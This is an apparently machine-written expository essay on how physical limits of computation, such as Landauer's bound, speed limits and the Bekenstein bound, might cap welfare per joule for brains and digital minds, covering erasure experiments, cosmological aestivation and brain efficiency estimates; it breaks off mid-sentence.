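# Physical limits of computation as upper bounds on welfare per unit of matter and energy

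## What it means to limit welfare by the physics of computation

The laws of physics limit how much computing a given quantity of energy or matter can support. Many philosophers and scientists think that all feelings, including pleasure and pain, arise from computation in a brain. If they are right, these limits may also limit how well or badly things can go for a physical mind, whether it belongs to an animal or runs on a chip. In its simplest form, the question is whether there is a maximum amount of happiness or suffering that one joule of energy or one kilogram of matter could support.

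Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that value has an upper limit. A region of finite size and energy can take only a finite number of distinguishable physical states, so a ranking of those states from worst to best has a bottom and a top. The argument depends on present physics being broadly right, as they acknowledge. It also doesn't establish how high the limit is, because a ranking doesn't specify how much better one state is than another. For example, if a system has only two possible states, one better than the other, the difference between them could be a faint itch or agony.

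### Bits, operations, energy and welfare

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Anything with two distinguishable states can store a bit, such as a switch, a magnetised spot on a disk, or even a single atom. An operation is one elementary step of computation, but different fields count different steps. Chip designers count logic gates, which take in a few bits and return a result. The gate AND, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Physicists who study heat count bit erasures, each of which resets a bit to 0 whatever it held before. AI developers count FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, on numbers in floating-point form (a computer's version of scientific notation). A single FLOP takes a great many logic gates, so a count of operations means little unless it specifies which kind is being counted.

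A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) use this figure in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* to estimate that one person's body performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, counting each chemical bond made or broken as one operation. That is about as many as all the world's electronic computers perform. But most of this chemistry keeps cells alive and continues through dreamless sleep, so the count is a poor measure of how much a person experiences.

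A system's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of its particles are consistent with its large-scale properties. In bits, it is the amount of information needed to specify the exact arrangement. A computer has to start from bits in a known state, so it needs negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. Adding one unit of entropy to a body takes more energy the hotter the body is.

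Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for it. Hedonists equate it with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a single experience. Other philosophers count satisfied preferences, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a digital mind could, for example, prefer that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare consists only of satisfied preferences, such a mind gets what it wants with almost no computation. Physical limits bear more directly on welfare in the hedonist's sense, because an experience needs a working brain or machine to produce it for as long as it lasts.

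### Three factors in welfare per joule

Simple bookkeeping breaks the welfare that a joule supports into three factors:

welfare per joule = operations per joule × moments of experience per operation × welfare per moment

The equation holds by definition, because the operations and the moments cancel. It shows where each number has to come from. A moment can be any fixed stretch of felt time, such as a tenth of a second of ordinary human consciousness. Doubling its length halves the number of moments and doubles the welfare in each, so the product stays the same. Welfare per moment is negative for a being in pain. Replacing operations per joule with operations per second per kilogram gives welfare per second per kilogram.

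Replying to Carl Shulman's argument that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, the philosopher Simon Knutsson wrote of "hedons per joule or per computation", a hedon being a unit of pleasure. Knutsson also noted that such ratios leave out the resources needed to make the hardware. Two machines might produce pleasure and pain equally well per joule while one of them took far fewer resources to build.

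For example, suppose a computer runs a brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the emulation feels what the original person would feel. Suppose it needs 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure for a human brain in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, and the computer performs 10^12 FLOP per joule. A moment of a tenth of a second then takes 10^14 FLOP, so one joule powers a hundredth of a moment. If an ordinary contented moment has a welfare of 1, welfare per joule is 0.01. A chip a thousand times more efficient would raise this to 10. If a far simpler program could have the same experience with a millionth of the FLOP, welfare per joule would rise a millionfold on the same chip. If emulations feel nothing, it is zero on any hardware.

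Physical limits apply only to operations per joule. The number of moments of experience per operation has to come from a theory of consciousness that specifies which physical processes are experiences and how many a given process contains. Such a number could exist under computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for experience. Integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with a system's physical cause-effect structure, so counting the operations in the system's program would not give this number.

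Even a functionalist would have trouble saying which minds exist on present-day hardware. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, Shiller (2025) describes how clusters of graphics processors interweave the computations for many chatbot conversations. If each conversation would give rise to a mind when run alone, it is unclear which minds, if any, the interwoven computations produce. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study of how many there may be in the coming decades, Shiller (2026) observes that counting basic operations avoids the problem of telling minds apart but requires some sense of what the counts mean.

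For labour, the conversion from computing to output can at least be tested. Epoch AI took OpenAI's computing capacity to be 10^25 FLOP per day. Dividing this by the brain figure gives enough capacity for about 100,000 digital workers, whereas Epoch AI's median estimate, from other methods, was 7 million, with very wide confidence intervals. No comparable test exists for experience, and the uncertainty about moments per operation is presumably much larger.

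Estimating welfare per moment requires a theory of valence, an account of what makes a state pleasant or unpleasant and to what degree. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that welfare per moment has a natural maximum, such as a feeling so intense that it takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern, because a larger mind could plausibly contain "a greater amount" of maximally intense experience. If so, the three factors are not independent. A larger mind uses more operations for each moment but may also get more welfare out of it. If welfare grows faster than the computation required, a few giant minds produce the most welfare per joule, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds do. The factors are therefore averages for one particular system, and one cannot multiply the best values from three different systems.

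A limit on operations per joule therefore does not, by itself, give a figure for welfare. It caps the product only if the other two factors are also capped, and nobody has derived caps on them from physics.

### Energy spent, energy held, and size

The "per joule" in "operations per joule" can also refer to two different things. The best-known physical limits on computing concern three separate resources.

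The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit releases. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a computer that releases one joule as heat can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. The limit falls in proportion to the temperature, which seems to allow unlimited computation. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation in an ever-cooling universe could alternate between activity and hibernation. Suppose it spends half of its remaining energy in each active period, and the surroundings cool to half their temperature between periods. Each period then has half the energy of the one before but needs half as much per bit, so the civilisation can erase the same number of bits in every period, forever, with a finite store of energy. Sandberg and Manheim give the standard reply that the accelerating expansion of the universe produces faint radiation at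 a fixed temperature. Error correction then always takes at least some minimum energy, which eventually exhausts any finite store.

Energy held is the energy present in the computer while it works, including the energy in its mass, and it limits the computer's speed. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system's average energy limits how many distinguishable states it can pass through per second. Each joule allows about 6 × 10^33 flips per second between two states, or half that rate through a long sequence of different states. Bremermann's limit is an earlier cap on speed, stated per kilogram. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, report that other physicists have largely disputed its derivation.

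These speed limits depend on how much energy a computer holds, and the computation need not use that energy up. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, compares the energy to money: a computer can borrow it from a store such as a battery, invest it in a logic gate, and return it once the gate has done its work. The figure of 6 × 10^33 is therefore the maximum number of operations per second for each joule held, not the total number of operations that a joule of fuel can power.

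In principle, a computer can recover all the energy it uses, because it can perform any computation without erasing bits. In practice, errors occur, and removing them releases heat. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that this produces about ε log(1/ε) of entropy per step, where ε is the probability of an error in one step. At one error in ten billion steps, this is roughly one erased bit for every 300 million steps. The energy dissipated therefore grows with the length of the computation even for a nearly perfect computer, at a rate determined by the error rate.

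Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a theoretical quantum system whose computing speed can grow without limit relative to its energy. The system spreads across many steps of the computation at once, like a broad wave travelling along a line. However many steps it completes, it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, so it obeys the Margolus-Levitin theorem but exceeds the speed limit that others had derived from it. Jordan concludes that a cap on computing speed also requires limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

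The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a system can hold, given its radius and total energy (Bekenstein 2004, *How does the entropy/information bound work?*). This limit on memory does not enter the equation for welfare per joule directly, but it restricts how detailed a mind of a given size and energy could be.

| Resource | Limit | What it caps | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
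| Energy spent | Landauer limit | Erasure | Bits erased per joule of heat |
| Energy held | Bremermann's limit, Margolus-Levitin theorem | Speed | State changes per second, per joule or kilogram present |
| Size together with energy | Bekenstein bound | Memory | Bits, for a given radius and energy |

### Why a ceiling matters in population ethics

Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is a creature that gains far more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. A moral theory that only adds up welfare seems to require giving it every resource. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries. In their example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times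 as much life.

The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, but had no trouble imagining millions more lives. A ceiling on welfare per joule would limit both, because one enormous mind and many small ones would draw on the same supply of energy. If human brains were already near that ceiling, super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more welfare than humans from the same resources, would be physically impossible. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude higher, such beings could have a claim to most available resources on any view that gives weight to total welfare.

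Specialists do not expect these limits to become pressing soon. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and most doubted that digital minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind. Their doubt carries more weight because the sample probably leaned towards people who already took digital minds seriously, but a forecast for one decade is weak evidence about what physics permits.

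## Erasing one bit of memory: the Landauer limit

One bit of memory is about the simplest system that the equation for welfare per joule can describe. Few people believe that a single bit feels anything, but the example matters because a computer running a mind dissipates at least the Landauer limit of energy for every bit it erases. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the limit in 1961.

### Why erasure releases heat

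Writing a new value over an unknown old one counts as an erasure, because the procedure works the same way whatever the bit held before. Suppose a memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. If a system has probability p_i of being in state i, its entropy is

S = −k Σ p_i ln p_i

Here ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. (Kelvins are the same size as degrees Celsius but start from absolute zero.) Before the erasure, the two states each have a probability of 1/2, which gives an entropy of k ln 2. Afterward, the memory is in state 0 with a probability of 1, which gives an entropy of zero, so the erasure lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2.

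The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. When surroundings at temperature T absorb an amount of heat Q, their entropy rises by Q/T. It follows that Q/T is at least k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C) this gives 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule. The two memory states have the same energy, so the heat cannot come from the memory. Whatever drives the erasure, such as a battery, has to supply that energy as work.

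A single gas molecule in a box shows why erasing a bit takes work. The left half of the box stands for 0 and the right half for 1, and a partition keeps the molecule on its side. Erasing the bit means removing the partition and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. This leaves the molecule on the left, wherever it started. As the piston moves, the molecule's collisions with it produce an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the current volume. Halving the volume against this pressure takes kT ln 2 of work, which the molecule passes on to the walls as heat.

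Logic gates can lose information in the same way. An AND gate returns 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a computer that discards the inputs cannot recover them from a 0. Swapping 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 loses no information, so the limit sets no minimum energy use for it. Reversible circuits also avoid losing information, by keeping enough of it to undo every step.

The second law holds on average, so the limit does too. Random jostling by the surrounding molecules sometimes helps an erasure, and a single erasure can then take less energy than kT ln 2.

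### Laboratory tests

For half a century nobody tested the limit, because the heat from one erased bit is far too small to measure with a thermometer. Physicists then found they could calculate the heat from a particle's path if they knew the forces on the particle at every moment.

The first such test, published in 2012, used a glass bead in water, two micrometres across, as the memory. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. A laser beam jumped between two points a micrometre apart, thousands of times a second, and attracted the bead to both. The bead stood for 0 at the left point and 1 at the right. The energy barrier between the points rose and fell with the power of the laser.

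At the start of each erasure, the barrier was more than 8 kT high, enough to keep the bead on its side for about 3,000 seconds. The experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, so that jostling water molecules could carry the bead across within about ten seconds. They then moved the whole cell of water at a steadily increasing speed, and the drag pushed the bead to the left. Finally they stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. They ran each version a few hundred times, with pushes lasting 5 to 40 seconds. Slower erasures released less heat. When they extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the average heat was 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT.

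The bead finished on the correct side in at most about 95 per cent of runs, and this average covers only those successful runs. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) removed that weakness. A camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that pushed the particle as if it were in a landscape with two valleys. Because the valleys existed only in the computer's program, the experimenters could shape them freely, and they chose a barrier of 13 kT, which the particle almost never crossed by accident. Full erasure required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the limit of slow operation.

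They also ran a control experiment in which they lowered and raised the barrier as before but never tilted the landscape, so the particle ended up in either valley at random and the memory still had two possible states. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of energy. The control is more informative than the erasure run because the handling was nearly identical and only the loss of a possible state differed. Electric circuits show the same pattern. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which moving charge slowly across a resistor, without erasing any information, dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

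Later experiments used hardware closer to that of working computers. In 2016 Hong, Bokor and colleagues erased bits in nanomagnets and found an energy loss consistent with the limit. Each nanomagnet was a piece of nickel-iron alloy less than 100 nanometres across that stored a bit in the direction of its magnetisation. Saira, Matheny and colleagues (2020), in *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of erasure with superconducting flux logic*, erased bits in a superconducting circuit, a technology already used to build fast processors. The circuit stores a bit in the magnetic flux through a loop, which settles at one of two values, representing 0 and 1.

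A magnetometer recorded this bit at 0.5 kelvin through 100,000 erasures of each kind, each lasting 50 milliseconds. The team calculated the work for every run and compared the distribution with theory. According to a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks, an erasure that takes work W should be e^(W/kT) times as likely as a reversed run that gives W back. The measured ratios agreed with this prediction within the error bars. The simple model of the circuit's dynamics fitted resets in one direction less well than resets in the other, and Saira and colleagues could not identify the reason.

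Some physicists and philosophers still doubted Landauer's argument when Jun and colleagues ran their test. The experiments show that the predicted minimum appears in real systems. However, they all infer heat or work from forces and observed changes of state. This inference relies on the standard thermodynamics of small systems, so the results would not persuade someone who also rejected that theory.

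### Cold memory and the cost of refrigeration

The limit is proportional to temperature, so it is much lower for a memory that works near absolute zero. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory studied at 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C), where the limit is only 4 × 10^-23 joules. The memory was a strip of niobium film 55 nanometres thick. Niobium is a superconductor at that temperature, and a magnetic field can pass through such a film as thin threads, called vortices, with electric currents circling around them. A vortex tends to stick at flaws in the film, and where two of these flaws lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex's position can store a bit.

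An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above the film tracked its position to within about a third of a nanometre. The work per cycle was as low as four times the Landauer limit. In the team's simulations, a full cycle at high frequency took four times as much work as an erasure, because the vortex always jumps twice in a cycle, there and back, whereas erasing a random bit takes one jump half the time and none the other half.

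With a slowly alternating current, the measured work even fell below the limit. This breaks no physical law, because the vortex was then hopping between the two points on its own, faster than the current drove it, and could not have stored a bit. For a vortex that does hold its bit, erasure in the simulations took about five times the limit in work at 150,000 cycles per second, and Fridman and colleagues estimate about ten times the limit at 250 million cycles per second. No one has yet measured a true erasure in this device.

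Refrigeration considerably shrinks the memory's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips, as Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, points out. The reason is the second law again. Heat Q that leaves the memory at a cold temperature T_c carries entropy Q/T_c, and the refrigerator has to deliver at least that much entropy to the warm room. At room temperature T_h this takes an amount of heat equal to Q × T_h/T_c, and the power supply provides the difference. If the memory releases the least heat possible, kT_c ln 2, the heat reaching the room is

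kT_c ln 2 × T_h/T_c = kT_h ln 2

This is exactly the limit at room temperature, so even a perfect refrigerator cannot lower the minimum. For the vortex memory, T_h/T_c is about 71, so 2 × 10^-22 joules in the cold, five times the limit there, becomes 1.4 × 10^-20 joules at room temperature, which is also five times the limit at that temperature. A refrigerator with a fifth of the ideal efficiency would raise this to about 25 times the limit.

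Cooling a computer can still be worthwhile because it makes thermal errors rarer and allows the use of superconductors, but the minimum energy for erasing a bit falls only if the surroundings are colder. A computer in deep space that radiated its heat to a sky at about 3 kelvin would have a limit about a hundred times lower than one on Earth.

### Why real erasure costs more than the limit

Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". A system can reach the bound only if its designer is free to use any physical process at all, and real computers work under constraints. Stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work in small systems far from equilibrium, expresses the balance as

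σ = ΔS + Σ Q_i/kT_i

Here ΔS is the change in the computer's entropy in units of k, and Q_i is the heat it gives to surroundings at temperature T_i. The entropy production σ is never negative. The Landauer limit corresponds to σ = 0, and each constraint on the process can increase σ.

Speed is one such constraint. In the glass-bead experiment, a push lasting τ seconds released an average of about (0.69 + 8.15/τ) kT of heat. A ten-second push released about 1.5 kT, more than twice the limit, and halving the time doubles the excess. Smaller and faster memories have a much shorter timescale than a bead in water, but Wolpert and colleagues cite theorems showing that any process that finishes in a finite time must release some excess heat.

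Reliability need not cost much in principle. If an erasure leaves the bit correct with probability p, the minimum heat is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The minimum heat for erasing one bit is 0.19 kT at a success rate of 80 per cent and 0.49 kT at 95 per cent, and it rises to kT ln 2 as the success rate approaches 100 per cent. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, measured both heat and errors in a micro-mechanical device and found heat close to the expected limit.

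Ordinary computer memory uses far more energy than the Landauer limit to erase bits reliably. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor that a transistor connects to a supply line. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) studied a silicon cell at room temperature in which they could count single electrons. They prepared the cell equally often as 0 and as 1, then set it to 1 and added up the heat released. The heat exceeded the limit at every setting, even with effectively unlimited time, and the excess grew as they made errors rarer.

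The cause is the number of resting places each device has. The bead and the vortex each have two, so a memory that holds 0 or 1 at random can be in equilibrium. A capacitor has only one, the charge that matches the voltage on its line, so a stored 0 or 1 is out of equilibrium. When the next erasure begins, charge flows back towards equilibrium and turns the stored energy into heat, however slowly the rest of the procedure runs.

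In the model that Shimizu and colleagues use, this heat grows with the square of the voltage difference between 0 and 1. With roughly one error per thousand erasures, the heat is about 4.3 kT, or six times the limit. Reducing the error rate to one in 10^15 would raise the heat to about 32 kT, or about 45 times the limit. The team expects the constraint to apply widely because most electronic circuits consist mainly of transistors and capacitors.

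An eraser also wastes heat when the data differ from what it was designed for. Suppose a memory holds 0 nine times out of ten. Its entropy is only 0.33 k, and a procedure designed for such bits could erase each one while releasing 0.33 kT of heat. The bead procedure would still release at least 0.69 kT, because lowering the barrier lets the bead move until its position no longer depends on where it started, which loses the information that it was probably on the left.

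Correlations between bits cause a similar loss. If two bits always hold the same value, the pair has only two possible states and an entropy of k ln 2, but erasing the bits separately releases at least 2kT ln 2 of heat. The clock in a digital chip adds to the loss because it repeats the same physical process on every tick while the statistics of the data change, and no single process is ideal for all of them.

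Present-day chips release several orders of magnitude more heat than the limit, partly for these reasons. But Wolpert and colleagues report that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, use an amount of energy within a factor of ten of the limit to decode genetic instructions. A system can therefore come close to the limit while doing useful work, at least for a simple task.

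### Whether to wait for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, a civilisation that wants as much computing as possible might do best to wait for the universe to cool. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that astronomers may see no sign of aliens because advanced civilisations are aestivating, or lying dormant until it is colder. The argument covers almost any goal that takes resources. One of their examples is happiness, since a civilisation that wanted the greatest number of the happiest possible minds would need computation to run them.

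The size of the gain depends on how far the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space, will cool. Its temperature is now about 3 kelvin and falls exponentially as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will drop below 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, the fixed temperature of the radiation that accelerating expansion itself produces, and the surroundings will get no colder after that. That is about 10^30 times colder than today, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits. By this estimate, the Earth's mass-energy could power more computation in the far future than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

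Sandberg and colleagues describe practical obstacles that reduce this figure. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, most memory errors would come from quantum tunnelling, in which particles leak through barriers, and further cooling would not prevent these errors. They suggest that a civilisation might sensibly start work at that point, after some 270 billion years, when the gain over today would be a factor of about 3 × 10^8. A civilisation's own waste heat would also limit how cold it could get. One that filled a supercluster of galaxies and used a single watt in total would stay at about 3 × 10^-11 kelvin. Near the final temperature, radiating away the heat of one erased bit would take 10^17 years, although a mind whose sense of time followed its rate of computation would not notice the delay.

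Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the scarce resource is negentropy, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature. They argue that the case for waiting depends on an unstated assumption that the entropy of erased bits must go into the cosmic background. This would be true if a civilisation's only store were something like an ideal battery, which supplies work but cannot absorb entropy, but the universe today is full of matter that can absorb it.

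For example, an engine can run on the heat flowing from a kilogram of water at 87 °C to another at 7 °C. The engine can power an eraser that puts its waste heat into the cooler water, and it stops when both reach 47 °C. No energy has left the water, but its total entropy has risen by about 66 joules per kelvin. In an ideal machine, this entire rise comes from erasing about 7 × 10^24 bits. The calculation does not depend on the temperature of outer space. Simply mixing the water would also bring it to 47 °C, but without erasing any bits.

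In general, a store of matter with entropy S, which could rise to S_max at the same energy, can erase at most (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) bits. A civilisation loses nothing by erasing them now. Waiting begins to pay only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every imbalance within that matter. The remaining imbalance is then between the matter and the sky. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the sky has temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is

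N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

At this stage, a civilisation would get far more erasures by waiting for the sky to reach its final temperature than by running its engine each time the sky cooled slightly. Each small drop in temperature ΔT yields erasures in proportion to (ΔT/T)², so even many such drops would add almost nothing after the first round. Waiting would yield a number roughly proportional to 1/T. Bennett and colleagues add that the civilisation could delay even this stage by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated container and using it as a heat sink that it controls.

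The reply succeeds on the main point, but it doesn't reduce the number of erasures possible in the far future, since warm matter under a sky close to absolute zero could still support an enormous number of them. An erasure today reduces the total by one bit, whereas the original argument implied that it would forfeit about 10^30 later erasures. This holds only if the entropy stays in matter that the civilisation controls. Stars and power stations let their heat escape into space, and no one can recover the later erasures it might have made possible. Both sides also use simplified models of an expanding universe, and Bennett and colleagues warn that the limited number of photons within reach could invalidate both the original argument and their own reply.

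They also dispute the idea that error correction is the only unavoidable use of negentropy. Driving a computation forward at a finite rate causes a kind of friction, which uses less negentropy per step as the steps get slower. Errors that occur at a constant rate have the opposite effect, because more of them accumulate during a slower step. If a step of duration t uses a/t of negentropy through friction and bt through errors, the total is smallest at t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). A mind that lived on a fixed stock of negentropy would therefore complete the most steps at that speed.

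### Welfare per joule or per bit of negentropy

The number of erasures that a joule can pay for depends on where the heat finally goes.

| Where the heat goes | Temperature (kelvin) | Least heat per erased bit (joules) | Most erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Deep space today | 3 | 2.9 × 10^-23 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Deep space in about 270 billion years | 10^-8 | 9.6 × 10^-32 | 1.0 × 10^31 |
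| Deep space at its final temperature | 2.7 × 10^-30 | 2.6 × 10^-53 | 3.9 × 10^52 |

Suppose, for illustration, that one contented moment requires 10^15 bit erasures. These take at least 2.9 × 10^-6 joules if the heat goes into a room on Earth, and about a hundredth of that if it goes into deep space today. The moment feels the same in both places and uses up at least 10^15 bits of negentropy in each. So even for a mind whose workings are fully known, the greatest possible welfare per joule depends on the temperature of the surroundings, while the greatest possible welfare per bit of negentropy is the same everywhere, because one bit of negentropy allows at most one erasure at any temperature.

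Sandberg and colleagues note that erasure could use up an ordered stock of spins, the tiny magnets inside atoms, instead of energy. Swapping an unknown bit with a spin known to point up resets the bit and leaves the spin's direction unknown. Information can also be used to extract work. The 2024 review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an engine built around a device that held single electrons at about a tenth of a kelvin, which extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work for each bit of information about them. Energy without negentropy cannot erase anything, so the two kilograms of lukewarm water cannot be used to erase one more bit, even though they contain as much energy as they did at the start.

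For minds that release their heat at about the same temperature, such as a human brain and a computer chip on Earth, the two units are proportional. Comparisons of their welfare per joule remain valid, provided that the joules measure usable energy that ends up as heat. The choice of unit matters in comparisons between distant places or eras, such as estimates of how much welfare the universe could ever contain. The consumption of a mind that erased almost no bits would be close to zero in either unit.

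## The human brain and AI chips compared with the Landauer limit

The human brain produces pleasure and suffering on about 20 watts. The further it is from the Landauer limit, the more welfare per joule a machine could get from the same computing. Published figures for this gap range from a factor of 1.26 to several million. The gap is easier to estimate for computer chips, because their makers publish how many operations they perform and how much power they draw.

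### The brain's energy budget

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). The share is closer to 50 per cent in infants. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers most of the work in cells. Neurons use much of it to pump charged atoms back across their membranes after electrical signals.

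Some of the brain's 20 watts only keeps its cells alive. *Energetic cost of brain functional connectivity*, which related the brain's glucose use to the strength of the connections between its regions, attributes 30 per cent of the total (roughly 6 watts) to this upkeep and 70 per cent (roughly 14 watts) to spontaneous activity. Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki (2025) note in *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* that the brain uses almost the same power at rest as during demanding decisions.

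Activity itself has two parts, computation and communication. A neuron computes by adding up the signals that arrive at its synapses, the junctions where other neurons contact it. If the total is large enough, it communicates by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, to the thousands of neurons it contacts. In a 2021 audit of energy use in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, William Levy and Victoria Calvert found that communication takes about 35 times as much energy as computation, roughly 3.5 watts against 0.1 watts.

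The split between computation and communication depends on which processes count as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had earlier assigned 99.998 per cent of the energy use to communication and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the Landauer limit. A neuron can therefore look almost perfectly efficient if one counts only 0.002 per cent of the energy it uses.

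At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the limit is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for at most

20 / (2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Levy and Calvert assign 0.1 watts of the brain's power to computation. At the Landauer limit, that power could erase at most about 3 × 10^19 bits per second. The brain's real rate of erasure is unknown.

### How many operations the brain performs

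Researchers estimate the brain's computing power as the number of FLOP per second a computer would need to do what the brain does, because neurons do not perform FLOPs that could be counted. In the best-known attempt, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods.

The method Joe Carlsmith trusted most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each event, reproducing the brain's work takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

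Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already do approximately, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave it less weight because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. He only briefly discussed a third method, based on how much information the brain's parts exchange. The fourth uses the Landauer limit and the brain's energy budget to set an upper bound. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough for the task, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it needs more than 10^21.

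Carlsmith did not consider the Landauer method conclusive. The limit caps the number of bits a brain erases, which differs from the number of FLOPs a computer needs to imitate it. A splash of water erases very little information in any useful sense, yet simulating it accurately takes an enormous number of FLOPs. If the fine chemical detail inside neurons matters, a simulation could need far more operations than the maximum number of bits the brain can erase.

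Much of the spread in published estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce a brain comes from whether they aim to match its performance or copy its physics. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, which gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP per second, depending on the level of detail. The top of that range is more than a hundred million times the brain's ceiling of 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Even a computer at the Landauer limit, erasing 32 bits per FLOP, would need about 95 gigawatts to run one brain at the highest level of detail.

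Work since 2020 has not narrowed the range much. The 2025 report counts the operations needed for each neuron and synapse and multiplies by the number of cells, so any extra complexity per synapse raises the total in proportion. Shiller still uses Carlsmith's 10^15 as the human benchmark. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma 2026) uses a range of 10^15 to 10^17, with a middle value of 10^16. The low end counts only spikes crossing synapses. Adding processing in dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs), and then slower chemical signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells, raises the total by orders of magnitude.

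Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, estimated the brain's rate in bits instead. At the 10 watts he assumed, the Landauer limit allows the brain to erase at most about 3 × 10^21 bits per second. For a lower bound, he imagined an artificial network with as many neurons as the brain, about 10^11, each switching on or off about ten times a second. If everything except the switching were reversible, the network would need to erase only about 10^12 bits per second. He thought both extremes unrealistic and expected the true figure to lie between 10^15 and 10^19 bits per second. The argument is rough and no longer appears in the main text of the paper's current version, but it has the advantage of using the same unit as the Landauer limit.

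### Why two papers disagree about the brain's efficiency

Sharma estimates the brain's efficiency at 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule by dividing 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second by 20 watts. The Landauer limit at room temperature is 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so the brain falls short by a factor of about 10^5 to 10^7. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, find that the brain uses 1.26 times the minimum energy and conclude that evolution has brought it almost to the limit.

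Both results come from the same simple ratio:

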